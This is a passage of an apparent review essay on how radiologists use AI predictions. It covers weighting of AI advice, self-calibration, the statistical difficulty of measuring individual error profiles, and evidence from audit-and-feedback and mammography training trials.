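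The errors needn't cancel exactly. With the weight of 0.26 that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would reach about 32% in this example, eight points too low. Giving the AI somewhat more weight would help her, but giving it full weight would leave her 17 points too high. Telling her that the AI is more accurate than she is could therefore help or hurt, depending on how much more weight she then gave it.

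A worse estimate also doesn't always lead to a worse decision. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the typical radiologist treats a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, which implies recommending follow-up whenever the probability is above one third. At that cutoff, probabilities of 40% and 57% both lead to follow-up, while 32% does not. At a cutoff of 50%, only the estimate of 57% would lead to the wrong decision.

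Feedback could in principle correct both errors by showing how often a finding was present for each combination of the radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction. These frequencies already account for the overlap, so the radiologist wouldn't have to estimate it. The counts from the prostate MRI experiment, where radiologists kept many false positives that the AI had called negative, are a crude version of this feedback. Separate accuracy scores for the radiologist and the AI can't correct both errors because they don't show how the two sets of mistakes are related.

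### What the radiologists knew about the AI

Radiologists may underweight an AI because they think it's less accurate than it is, or because they combine probabilities badly despite knowing how accurate it is. Feedback could correct the mistaken belief, but it may do little to help them combine probabilities better. Agarwal and colleagues don't determine which explanation is right.

The radiologists had plenty of information about the AI. Before they began, they received materials explaining how its developers had built it, how well it performed on various findings, and how it compared with radiologists in earlier research. They saw 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, learned that the AI used only the X-ray, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in clinical practice.

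Most radiologists had seen favourable figures about the AI and didn't consider it inaccurate, yet they gave its predictions about a quarter of the weight they would deserve if they were independent of the radiologists' own evidence. This is a reason to doubt that general information about an AI's accuracy is enough to make clinicians weigh it correctly. But it doesn't show what effect such information has, because every radiologist received the training, and they might have underweighted the AI even more without it. They also didn't learn how accurate they were, or how much their evidence overlapped with the AI's.

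How the AI compared with radiologists depended on the reference standard. It outperformed 78% of them when the standard was the five experts' judgement, but only 43% to 48% when Agarwal and colleagues instead used the average judgement of the other radiologists in the experiment. A radiologist who considered the AI about average would therefore underestimate it by the experts' standard but be right by the other. The main findings about when AI support helped and harmed were similar under both standards.

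Evidence from routine practice also suggests that some clinicians misjudge AI support. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism. Some rejected half of the AI's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients or skills differed greatly, some must have relied on the AI too much or too little.

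The share of the AI's positive results that radiologists rejected fell from 30% initially to 12% by the second year. Radiologists may have been too sceptical at first and learned from experience, or they may have become less careful. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because they record only whether radiologists agreed with the AI, not who was right. When radiologists diagnosed an embolism that the AI hadn't found, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days were ones where both agreed that there was no embolism. Some of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, but in other cases treatment may have cleared the clot before the second scan.

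### Dividing the cases instead

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists' errors can be corrected, hospitals should mostly assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI support. In their proposed system, the AI reads every X-ray first. Its prediction $s^A$ then determines which of the three options, $\tau$, decides the case:

$$\tau^*(s^A)=\arg\min_{\tau}\;\big[m\cdot V_\tau(s^A)+C_\tau\big]$$

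$V_\tau$ is the expected harm from wrong decisions, measured in missed findings, and $m$ is the dollar cost of one missed finding. $C_\tau$ is the cost of the reader's time. Agarwal and colleagues set it at $10 for a radiologist, with or without AI, and at zero for the AI alone.

They worked this out in detail for airspace opacity. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should read without the AI's prediction. When the AI predicts with high confidence that the finding is absent, it does better alone than a radiologist who sees its prediction. When its prediction is uncertain, radiologists do better than the AI, and they do best without seeing the prediction. The most accurate division of cases would reduce harm from wrong decisions and save about $4.90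 of radiologist time per patient, compared with having a radiologist read every case unaided.

The calculation takes the radiologists' errors as fixed, so it doesn't show that feedback can't work. If the radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the same method would assign many more cases to radiologists with AI support. Agarwal and colleagues mention training and feedback as subjects for further research. But the result gives hospitals an alternative to compare feedback with, because hiding the AI's uncertain predictions might still work better than a feedback programme that slightly improves assisted reading.

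The calculation has limits too. It treats one finding at a time, although a real X-ray can show several, and it uses predictions from a 2019 system. Letting software decide cases alone also faces legal and regulatory obstacles that don't apply to feedback.

### Judging one's own accuracy

A radiologist who misjudges herself could misuse even an AI she understands perfectly. She may reject good advice if she overestimates her own accuracy, or give up right answers too easily if she underestimates it. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, cite Miller and colleagues, who found no consistent correlation between clinicians' confidence and the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that clinicians do misjudge themselves, but it doesn't show how that affects their use of AI.

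In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied that effect in 249 online participants, who weren't clinicians. They answered multiple-choice logic questions alone, saw an AI's advice, and could then revise their answers. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

| First six questions | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
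|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimated their score | 65% | 67% | 72% |
| Estimated it correctly | 58% | 41% | 61% |
| Overestimated it | 27% | 27% | 45% |

He et al. conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. The result is weaker than it looks, because they measured overestimation and reliance on the same six questions. Someone who expected to score four, but scored three because she kept a wrong answer when the AI was right, counts as an overestimator. Rejecting good advice would then have caused the overestimate, rather than the reverse. The RSR figures are also very noisy, because the AI was wrong on only two questions per set.

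Between the two sets, about half of the participants also took a tutorial in which they answered four more questions, then saw the right answers and an explanation of any mistakes. Among the 87 who had misjudged their score on the first set, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Participants who had overestimated their score then seemed to use the AI better, with RAIR rising from 24% to 36% and RSR from 29% to 52%. Those who had underestimated it got worse, with RAIR falling from 68% to 45% and RSR from 72% to 30%.

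He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made some underestimators overconfident, or made them less willing to use the AI by showing them its mistakes. This is plausible, especially because the AI was wrong on half of the tutorial questions but only a third of the other questions. If the suggestion is right, telling underestimators that they are better than they thought could do harm.

But most underestimators had scored unusually well on the first set, and most overestimators had scored badly, so both groups would probably have moved towards the average on the second set without any tutorial. The before-and-after figures can't rule this out because they have no comparison group. When He and colleagues compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who hadn't, they found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance on the second set.

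In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the readings of 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, covering 15 findings. He treated a 20% probability for a finding, for example, as an answer of "absent" with 80% confidence. He then measured the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy without AI. To avoid measuring everything on the same cases, he always left out the patient on whom he measured the radiologist's improvement.

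Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap gained more from AI support. A gap one standard deviation smaller was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points (p = 0.026). That is small in absolute terms, but the average gain from AI was only 0.52 points. The association disappears if the analysis doesn't account for accuracy. The coefficients imply that this is because more accurate radiologists tended to have smaller gaps but had less to gain from the AI.

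The finding is tentative. Martin hadn't registered the analysis in advance, and the association was no longer statistically significant when he gave each radiologist equal weight (p = 0.054) or used a different measure of how well probabilities matched outcomes (p = 0.24). The finding does agree with an earlier experiment that Martin ran with Caplin and others, in which online participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21. But even a firm association wouldn't show that reducing a radiologist's gap would help her, because the radiologists who judged themselves well may also have been more careful in other ways.

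Poorly judged probabilities probably don't explain the harm from AI support in the chest X-ray experiment. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the radiologists' stated probabilities to match how often findings were actually present, and AI support still helped and harmed in the same situations as before. But they made this adjustment after the radiologists had given their answers, so it can't show how the radiologists would have used the AI if they had judged themselves better.

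Ma and colleagues tested whether improving people's confidence judgements changes how they use AI. They wanted confidence to match accuracy on individual cases, whereas the tutorial by He and colleagues dealt with overall scores. A radiologist who is right 70% of the time might be right 90% of the time when she feels sure and 50% when she doesn't. She has good reason to follow a fairly accurate AI when she feels unsure, but not when she feels sure.

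Their experiments compared three methods: asking people to consider why their answer might be wrong, asking them to treat it as a bet, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence matched their results. In an experiment without AI, feedback brought participants' confidence closer to their accuracy. So did considering why they might be wrong, but participants found this more demanding and liked it less. In another experiment, with AI advice, improving people's confidence judgements reduced under-reliance on the AI and improved their performance, but did not reduce over-reliance.

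This is more encouraging for feedback than the tutorial result, but it is indirect evidence about clinicians. In the first experiment, for instance, participants predicted people's income. A similar test with radiologists would be easy to add to existing designs. The radiologists in the prostate MRI experiment rated their confidence on every scan, so their feedback page could have shown how often they were right when they felt sure and when they felt unsure.

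## Whether a clinician's and an AI's errors can be measured well enough to report

Feedback can correct such misjudgements only if the figures in it are roughly right. A hospital can measure an AI's errors fairly well, because it can run the software on thousands of old scans. One radiologist's errors are harder to measure, because she may need years to read enough cases of each type. If she and the AI disagree often, the hospital can tell her roughly who is usually right when they do, but it usually can't give her a reliable breakdown by type of case.

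### What goes into an error profile

To build an error profile, a hospital needs to know, for every case, the true answer according to a reference standard, the radiologist's unaided reading, the AI's output, and the features that define the type of case, such as lesion size. It then counts how often the radiologist and the AI were each right, overall and for each type of case.

A radiologist's errors can be compared reliably with an AI's only if both judged the same cases. *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (2026) compares an AI that found 95.2% of cancers with five radiologists who found 82.7% on average, and suggests that the AI could read first and radiologists could review what it flags. But the AI was scored on different cases from the 22 that the radiologists read. One set may have been harder, and we can't tell how often the AI and the radiologists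 would have disagreed or who would have been right.

A hospital can collect an AI's outputs without affecting patients. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, describe a Birmingham screening service that ran an AI silently for eight months alongside its usual human readers. They reviewed the cases where the AI and the humans disagreed, and recorded breast density, the type and size of the abnormality, the make of the mammography machine and the pathology results.

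Even a large collection can contain few informative cases. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025), van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues started with 1,829 mammograms, which 39 readers had interpreted 9,843 times. They found only 26 usable cancers that the AI had missed and a reader had found, or the reverse. The 15 that the AI had missed were smaller than the 11 that readers had missed (median 9 mm against 21 mm, p = 0.0014). Calcifications (specks of calcium) seemed more common in the cancers that readers had missed, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.396). A cancer could count as missed by readers even if only one of them had missed it, so the comparison doesn't describe any individual reader's errors.

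Fourteen radiologists then described the 26 cancers and agreed poorly about features such as shape and margins, so a breakdown by those features would depend heavily on who sorted the cases. The categories must also be ones that a radiologist can recognise while she is deciding, such as breast density. The tumour's pathology would not work, because she learns it only after a biopsy.

### Who is right when they disagree

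A radiologist needs more than two separate accuracy scores to work out how far to trust the AI over herself. Suppose again that she is right on 70 of 100 scans and the AI is right on 80. How often the AI is right when they disagree depends on how many scans they both get wrong.

| Overlap between their mistakes | Only the AI right | Only the radiologist right | AI right when they disagree | Accuracy if she always picked the right side |
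|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 10 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| Partial | 20 | 10 | 67% | 90% |
| None | 30 | 20 | 60% | 100% |

In every row, the AI gets ten more scans right than she does, so she can infer that it is right more often than she is when they disagree. But she can't tell whether she is right in none of those cases or in two out of five.

In the prostate MRI experiment, when the radiologist disagreed with the AI, the AI's all-clears were usually right and its warnings were usually wrong. A useful report would therefore give a separate figure for each kind of disagreement.

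### How precise the figures are

The first round of the same experiment included 23 scans with cancer. A radiologist who finds 18 of them has a sensitivity of 78%. The 95% interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 58% to 90%. For an AI that finds 19 of the 23, it runs from about 63% to 93%. These results are too imprecise to tell which of them is better at finding cancer.

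Because the clinician and the AI read the same scans, the proper comparison uses only the cancers that one found and the other missed. Even if the AI found all of these, there would have to be at least six for the difference to be statistically significant at p < 0.05 (an exact test gives p = 0.03 for six and 0.06 for five).

The radiologists disagreed with the AI on about 23 of the 75 scans on average. If a radiologist is right in 9 of 20 disagreements, the 95% confidence interval for how often she is right runs from about 26% to 66%, which is too wide to tell whether she is usually right or usually wrong when she disagrees with the AI.

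Splitting the disagreements by direction leaves fewer cases in each group, but a lopsided result can still be informative. For a typical radiologist in the experiment, the AI might be right in 10 of the 12 disagreements where it cleared a scan she had flagged. The interval is about 55% to 95%, so the AI is probably right more often than she is in these cases. If the AI was right in 3 of the 10 disagreements where it flagged a scan she had cleared, the interval is about 11% to 60%, which is too wide to tell which of them is right more often.

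A figure above 50% is enough reason to follow the AI only if a missed cancer is no worse than a false alarm. If a missed cancer is four times as bad, the AI's all-clears would have to be right in more than 80% of these disagreements, and 12 cases are too few to establish that.

The number of disagreements $n$ needed for a margin of error $w$ is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

where $p$ is the share in which the AI is right. The table assumes $p = 0.5$, which requires the most cases. The ten figures in the last two rows stand for five types of case, each split by the direction of the disagreement.

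| What the report gives | Disagreements needed | Scans needed if they disagree on 30% | Scans needed if they disagree on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One figure, within 20 points | 24 | 80 | 480 |
| One figure, within 10 points | 96 | 320 | 1,920 |
| Ten figures, within 20 points | 240 | 800 | 4,800 |
| Ten figures, within 10 points | 960 | 3,200 | 19,200 |

The radiologists and the AI disagreed on 30% of the prostate scans, but those were difficult cases and many patients had cancer. The last two rows also assume that disagreements are spread evenly over the ten groups, but some groups will be rarer and take longer to fill. With ten independent figures, there is a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true value, so the most striking result in a detailed report may well be due to chance.

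Missed cancers are especially hard to measure in screening, where few patients have cancer. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, radiologists had a sensitivity of 69.9% (interval 61.7% to 77.3%) and an AI had 67.1% (58.8% to 74.8%). The difference wasn't significant. These percentages correspond to 100 and 96 of the 143 cancers in about 90,000 examinations. A radiologist who read 5,000 such examinations a year would see about eight cancers a year, and would need about ten years to measure her sensitivity to within ten percentage points. She would need less time where cancer is more common.

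False alarms are much easier to measure than missed cancers. After one year, the same radiologist would know her specificity to within about one point. Personal feedback in screening could therefore give a precise figure for false alarms but only a rough one for missed cancers. A radiologist who responded only to the precise figure might miss more cancers.

Researchers can largely avoid the problem of small samples when measuring an AI's errors by using large archives. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* compared an AI with radiologists on 257,671 mammograms and broke down their disagreements by type of cancer. The study plan still included a separate statistical test for comparisons with too few disagreements. An archive of this size can show what radiologists as a group tend to miss, but not whether a particular radiologist fits the pattern.

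### Luck in individual scores

Unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the average on new cases, which is called regression to the mean. This probably happened in the tutorial experiment by He and colleagues. A hospital that gave feedback only to its lowest scorers would therefore probably see their scores rise even if the feedback had no effect.

Equally skilled clinicians can get quite different scores by chance. If eight equally skilled radiologists each read a different set of 75 scans and were right on 63% on average, their highest and lowest scores would typically be about 16 percentage points apart by chance alone. In the prostate MRI experiment, the gap was 12 points. Chance would have produced a gap smaller than 16 points there, because all eight radiologists read the same scans and some scans are easy or hard for everyone. But much of the variation on their feedback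 pages could still have been due to chance.

One remedy is shrinkage, which moves each score towards the group average, and moves it further when it rests on fewer cases:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\sigma_r^2\,\mu_0 + \sigma_0^2\,\mu_r}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_r^2}$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the radiologist's own score, $\mu_0$ is the group average, $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance that chance adds to her score, and $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance in true skill between radiologists.

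Suppose the group average is 65%, true skill has a standard deviation of 4 points, and a radiologist scores 57% on 75 scans. Her score has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so adjusting it toward the group average gives 62%. With 300 scans, the adjusted score would be 60%. The adjusted score predicts her future performance better than the raw score does, but with few cases it is mostly the group average and so is hardly personal feedback.

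### Whether experience can replace measurement

If experience reliably predicted who gains from AI support, a hospital could base its advice on seniority instead of measuring each clinician. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and Predictors of the Effects of AI Assistance on Radiologists*, tested whether it does with 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment, across 15 findings. They measured the gain as how much AI reduced the average gap between a radiologist's probabilities and the expert panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100.

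The radiologists did seem to differ in how much they gained. Yu and colleagues shrank the individual estimates of gain, then used them to split 136 of the radiologists into halves. Average error fell by 0.47 points in one half and rose by 0.36 in the other.

The researchers then tried to use years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools to predict which radiologists would gain more. Those with higher predicted gains improved by 0.07 points, and those with lower predicted gains by 0.09. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.3 points, so a modest link between predicted and actual gains is possible, but one strong enough to sort radiologists reliably is unlikely.

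Unaided error didn't reliably predict the gain from AI either. Yu and colleagues found a strong association when they measured both on the same cases (p < 0.001), but it was no longer significant when they used separate cases, a method they call split sampling. Using the same cases creates a false association because a radiologist who misjudges a scan in a momentary lapse probably won't repeat the mistake when she sees the scan with AI. The lapse therefore raises both her unaided error and her apparent gain.

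The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered much more. When the prediction was within 20 points of the expert panel's probability, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. In the rare cases where it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by about 17 points.

Yu and colleagues suggest measuring each radiologist's response to AI directly, on cases that resemble the hospital's own patients. This is sensible in principle, but most radiologists in their study read only 30 cases with AI and 30 without, which is too few to estimate one radiologist's response reliably.

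Martin's later analysis scored yes-or-no answers from all 227 radiologists. Those who were less accurate unaided tended to gain more, although this narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). The association was stronger after he accounted for how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and a radiologist one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more (p = 0.005). Among 140 radiologists he selected to approximate the earlier sample, the association was in the same direction but wasn't significant (p = 0.195). The earlier analysis may therefore have found no link with skill because it had too little data or measured error differently.

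Other studies of experience had different results. Non-experts gained more than experts in the prostate study with 61 readers, according to Consultant360. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, the average AUROC of three less experienced clinicians rose from 0.735 to 0.818 with AI. But the study had only five readers, and two of the three less experienced ones were emergency physicians, so the effect of experience is hard to separate from that of specialty.

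In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026), residents changed their scores more than experts did after seeing the AI, but diagnostic performance didn't improve significantly. A meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, found that junior clinicians with AI did worse than senior clinicians with AI, after accounting for the type of imaging. This compares final performance, so it doesn't show which group gained more. Less experienced clinicians may well gain more on some tasks, but seniority is a poor substitute for measuring individual clinicians.

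### Missing answers and unrepresentative cases

A hospital often learns the correct diagnosis only for patients whose results a clinician found suspicious. In the Birmingham service, human readers recalled 416 women for further assessment, and 78 of them had breast cancer. Those results show who was right when the humans recalled a woman and the AI would not have. If only the AI would have recalled her, she would normally go home without a biopsy, and any cancer might be found months or years later. If she had cancer, a profile that treated her as healthy in the meantime would count the AI's correct warning as a false alarm.

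Van Winkel and colleagues used biopsy results or at least a year of follow-up, which reduces this problem but delays the feedback. Follow-up can also leave some cancers undiagnosed. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, for example, calculates sensitivity as a share of known positive cases, so any undiagnosed cancers would make the figure too high.

Expert judgement is quicker, but experts disagree. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, three readers' agreement on whether a knee X-ray showed arthritis was 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice of standard also affected comparisons between the 51 students who took part. More extraverted students were significantly less accurate when scored against the original labels, but not when scored against the panel's.

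Even with correct answers, a test set can mislead if the disease is more common in it than in practice. In the collections that van Winkel and colleagues used, 14% to 30% of cases were cancers, whereas radiologists in *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* detected about one cancer per thousand examinations. Suppose a radiologist clears a scan and the AI flags it. The probability that the AI is right is

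$$\frac{\pi u}{\pi u+(1-\pi)v}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of patients with the disease, $u$ is how often this disagreement occurs among patients who have it, and $v$ is how often it occurs among those who don't. The prostate MRI counts give $u$ = 14.7% and $v$ = 12.7%. With cancer in 31% of patients, as in that experiment, the AI is right in 34% of these disagreements. The share would fall to 11% if one patient in ten had cancer, and rise to 54% if half of them did.

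A hospital could therefore estimate $u$ and $v$ from a test set and insert its own disease rate. This assumes that $u$ and $v$ are the same in the clinic as in the test set, which may not be true. Radiologists may be less suspicious when cancer is rare, and the cancers in the test set may be easier or harder to see.

### When the software changes

An error profile applies to one version of an AI at one threshold. Van Winkel and colleagues used a mammography AI that gives a suspicion score from 0% to 100%, and they followed the vendor's advice to count scores of 10% or more as positive. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms and more missed cancers, even though the model stayed the same.

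An update can also change which kinds of case the AI gets wrong. A radiologist who has learned that the AI misses small lesions has good reason to discount its all-clear when she sees a small lesion herself. If a new version is much better at detecting small lesions, the same habit could lead her to reject good advice.

The hospital can rebuild the profile quickly if it has kept the scans, the true answers and the unaided readings. It only has to run the new version of the AI on the stored scans and count the errors again. Readings that radiologists made while seeing the old version's output can't replace the unaided ones.

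Small improvements will still be hard to confirm. If the new version finds an extra one in ten cancers and misses none that the old one found, the hospital would need about 60 stored cancers to expect six extra detections, the minimum for a statistically significant result. It would need more if the new version also missed some cancers that the old one found. The developer must not have trained the new version on the stored scans, or it will probably score better on them than on future patients' scans.

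## Whether feedback on a clinician's own performance changes practice

Hundreds of trials have tested whether clinicians change their practice after receiving a report on their own results. On average they do, but only slightly, and most of these trials dealt with prescribing or ordering tests. The evidence from radiologists is more limited. In one trial, giving radiologists their personal scores didn't improve their practice. In another, radiologists did better on a test after working through cases with the answers explained. None of these trials measured whether clinicians became better at choosing between their own answer and an AI's.

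### Small average gains from audit and feedback

The closest well-studied method to performance feedback is audit and feedback, in which someone measures a clinician's practice over a period, compares it with a standard, and gives her the results. Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Audit and feedback*, reviewed 292 randomized trials of this method for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The review covers evidence up to June 2020, and the 2026 edition has the same figures.

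The trials measured how often clinicians followed recommended practice. In the 177 trials that compared feedback with a control group on such measures, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ranged from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so about a quarter of the trials showed no gain or a loss. When the reviewers gave larger trials more weight, the average gain was 6.2 points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2). An earlier edition of the review covered 140 trials and found a median gain of 4.3 points, according to *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*.

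Some of the gain probably came from measures other than feedback. More than half of the groups in the trials also received education, and effects were larger where feedback was combined with more measures of this kind. Ivers and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate and judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias.

They also looked for features of the feedback that went with larger or smaller effects.

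| Feature | Effect on practice |
|---|---|
| Clinicians had more room to improve | Larger |
| Results for the individual, not the team | Larger |
| Comparison with top performers or a benchmark | Larger |
| Comparison with the average of all peers | No clear difference |
| Support from a local colleague whom the clinician knows | Larger |
| Discussion or other interaction, not only text or a lecture | Larger |
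| A plan with specific advice for improvement | Larger |
| Clinicians helping to write that plan | No clear difference |
| More measures in the report | No clear difference |
| Repeated feedback | Smaller |

Arithmetic explains part of the first row. Across the trials, feedback multiplied the odds of the recommended practice by 1.47. That would take a clinician who follows the practice 50% of the time to about 60%, but one who already follows it 90% of the time only to 93%. Regression to the mean can't explain the overall gain, because it would affect the control groups as well.

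Most of the other rows rest on comparisons between trials, so they are only suggestive. For example, hospitals that found a respected colleague to present the results may also have been keener to improve. The result on repetition is especially doubtful because the earlier edition found the opposite, with larger effects when clinicians received feedback more than once. Researchers may have repeated feedback where they expected practice to be hard to change. Trials that directly compared two versions of feedback give firmer support for showing clinicians how they compare with peers, and for helping them identify and act on the most important problems.

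By these standards, the page of feedback that Chen and colleagues gave radiologists reading prostate MRI was fairly weak, because each radiologist read it alone and it came with no plan for using the AI differently.

### Why feedback can make performance worse

Research on other kinds of work gives more reason for caution. Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 comparisons of people who did and didn't receive feedback on a task. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, enough to put a typical person with feedback ahead of about 66% of those without it. But in more than a third of the comparisons, the people with feedback did worse. Chance variation between samples couldn't explain this. Whether the feedback reported success or failure made no difference on average.

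Two years later, Kluger and DeNisi offered a possible explanation in *Feedback Interventions*. People compare feedback with a goal or standard and try to close any gap, but they can attend to only a few gaps at a time, and feedback changes which ones. A radiologist who learns that she misses more cancers than her colleagues might start to think about how she searches an image, or to wonder whether she is a good radiologist. Wondering about her ability takes up mental effort that she needs for the scan, and it may cause emotions that interfere with her work.

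Some of the results in the meta-analysis fit this account. Feedback that contained praise or destructive criticism, both of which direct attention to the person, helped less than feedback that contained neither. Feedback also helped more on simple or familiar tasks, where people have attention to spare. Kluger and DeNisi note that the people who most need feedback therefore probably benefit least from it. They recommend combining feedback with goals that people have set beforehand, because a goal tends to keep attention on the task.

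Kluger and DeNisi's theory is tentative, and they admit that they can't say which features of a task make feedback work. Their explanation deals with motivation rather than learning, but they cite earlier research in which feedback interfered with learning to make judgements. Making judgements is closer to a radiologist's work than most office or classroom tasks.

Their account is also hard to reconcile with two findings from audit and feedback. Comparison with top performers was associated with larger effects, although comparing people with others should draw their attention to themselves. Clinicians with the most room for improvement also gained more rather than less. The tasks may explain the difference, though this is a guess. A doctor who decides to stop prescribing antibiotics for colds can do so the same afternoon, but a radiologist can't find more cancers just by deciding to.

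If the theory is right, the wording of feedback about AI matters. Showing a radiologist that the AI scores higher than she does can lead her to think about her own standing, whereas a statement such as "when the AI clears a scan that you find suspicious, it is usually right" is about the next case. The page in the prostate MRI experiment was closer to a score comparison, though the results don't show whether it led radiologists to think about their standing.

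### Personal scores for mammogram readers

In *Impact of an Educational Intervention Designed to Reduce Unnecessary Recall*, Carney, Abraham and colleagues (2012) tested performance feedback on radiologists in their ordinary work. Recall rates in breast screening, meaning how often women are called back for more tests, are higher in the United States than in other countries. The researchers hoped to lower these rates without detecting fewer cancers.

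The feedback was part of an online programme that took about an hour. Radiologists saw their own sensitivity, specificity, recall rate and cancer detection rate beside national benchmarks and their peers' results. They also learned how rare breast cancer was among their own patients, and considered whether fear of lawsuits led them to recall too many women. At the end of each part, they could write down goals for changing their practice.

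The researchers randomly assigned some radiologists to take the programme at once and others to take it later. They compared recall rates in real practice during the nine months before the programme with those in later nine-month periods.

| Radiologists who finished the programme | Recall rate before | Recall rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback at once (23) | 11.2% | 10.4% |
| Feedback later (9) | 8.7% | 9.2% |

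The apparent mild improvement in these raw rates could be regression to the mean, since the two groups started well apart and moved towards each other. After the researchers adjusted for differences among the radiologists and among their patients, the result pointed the other way. In the first nine months, radiologists who had received feedback had 12% higher odds of recalling a woman than those still waiting for it, relative to where each group had started (interval 0% to 27%, p = 0.057). Carney and colleagues conclude that the programme had no detectable effect. Radiologists who had typed in realistic goals for themselves did no better than the others.

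The trial was too small to settle the question. Of 196 eligible radiologists, only 41 finished the programme, and 32 of those had the data needed for the analysis. The adjusted interval is probably also too narrow, because the statistical model seems to include a separate recall rate for each radiologist but not a separate trend over time. That would overstate how much evidence thousands of mammograms from only 31 radiologists provide.

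Follow-up lasted up to 18 months for the group that received feedback first. But the other group had also taken the programme by the second nine months, so only the first nine months compare feedback with none. The trial found no early benefit, and it can't show whether one would have lasted.

### Answers and explanations for each case

Geller, Bogart and colleagues (2014), in *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation*, tried a more intensive method. After a first test of 109 mammograms, they randomly assigned 119 radiologists to three groups. One group worked through 40 cases on a DVD, alone and at their own pace. Another worked through the same cases in a one-day seminar led by two experts. The third was a control group. Of the 119 radiologists, 102 finished the trial.

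Radiologists using the DVD decided whether to recall each woman and marked the finding that worried them. The software immediately showed whether they were right, then displayed the images again with the important findings marked and an explanation of why an expert would or wouldn't recall the patient. Geller and colleagues had chosen cases to cover findings that radiologists had often missed or misread in the first test. In the seminar, the experts gave the explanations in person after projecting the group's anonymous answers on a screen.

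Most of the radiologists took a second test of 110 new mammograms about three to nine months later. The researchers scored it against the patients' cancer status and against the recall decisions of a panel of three experts. An odds ratio above 1 means the named group did better than the control group.

| Second test | DVD | Seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, by the experts' standard | 1.34 (p = 0.050) | No significant difference |
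| Specificity, by the experts' standard | No significant difference | 0.80 (p = 0.048) |
| Specificity, by cancer status | No significant difference | 0.79 (p = 0.015) |
| Share of recalls that were correct, by the experts' standard | 1.94 (p = 0.004) | No significant difference |
| Share of recalls that were correct, by cancer status | 1.81 (p = 0.045) | No significant difference |

The DVD seems to have helped, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The trial compared two methods with the control group on four measures and by two standards, making 16 comparisons. A strict correction for 16 comparisons would require p-values below about 0.003, and the best result narrowly misses that threshold. The clearest gains were in agreement with the experts about whom to recall, and the test included only 15 cancers. The share of radiologists who improved at all didn't differ significantly between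 the groups.

It is also unclear why the seminar led to more false alarms even though it used the same cases. Talking through missed cancers in front of colleagues may have made radiologists more cautious. The seminar ran only twice and had fewer participants than the DVD group, so chance could also explain the result.

Every participant, including those in the control group, received a report on each test that compared their results with those of the experts and the other participants. The trial therefore shows what answers and explanations add to the report, but it can't show what the report itself achieved, because no group went without one. The control group's sensitivity rose by 7% by the experts' standard, but practice or a change in the difficulty of the test could have caused that.

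Together, the two trials favour explained cases over a page of scores, but they differed in more than the type of feedback. Carney and colleagues measured what radiologists did with their own patients, which is harder to change than test results. Their programme was also much shorter, and they suggest that one hour may not have been enough. They cite a course of three to four days after which 12 radiologists found 40% more cancers. At an American health plan, radiologists received their results along with measures such as second opinions until they improved, and cancer detection rose within a few years without more recalls. Both groups received so much besides scores that the effect of the scores can't be isolated.

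Britain's national breast screening programme presents the same difficulty. It sets standards for reading mammograms, and regional coordinators regularly go over radiologists' results with them. Carney and colleagues point out that all of the programme's radiologists receive the whole package, so there is no comparison group. Geller and colleagues prepared their test sets and feedback in much the same way as PERFORMS, a British project for mammogram readers. Their trial therefore indirectly supports the idea that such schemes improve test results, but it doesn't show that they change radiologists' decisions about real patients. A National Academies workshop on reading breast images listed how long gains from test sets and mentoring last among the questions that still needed research.

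### Feedback from software

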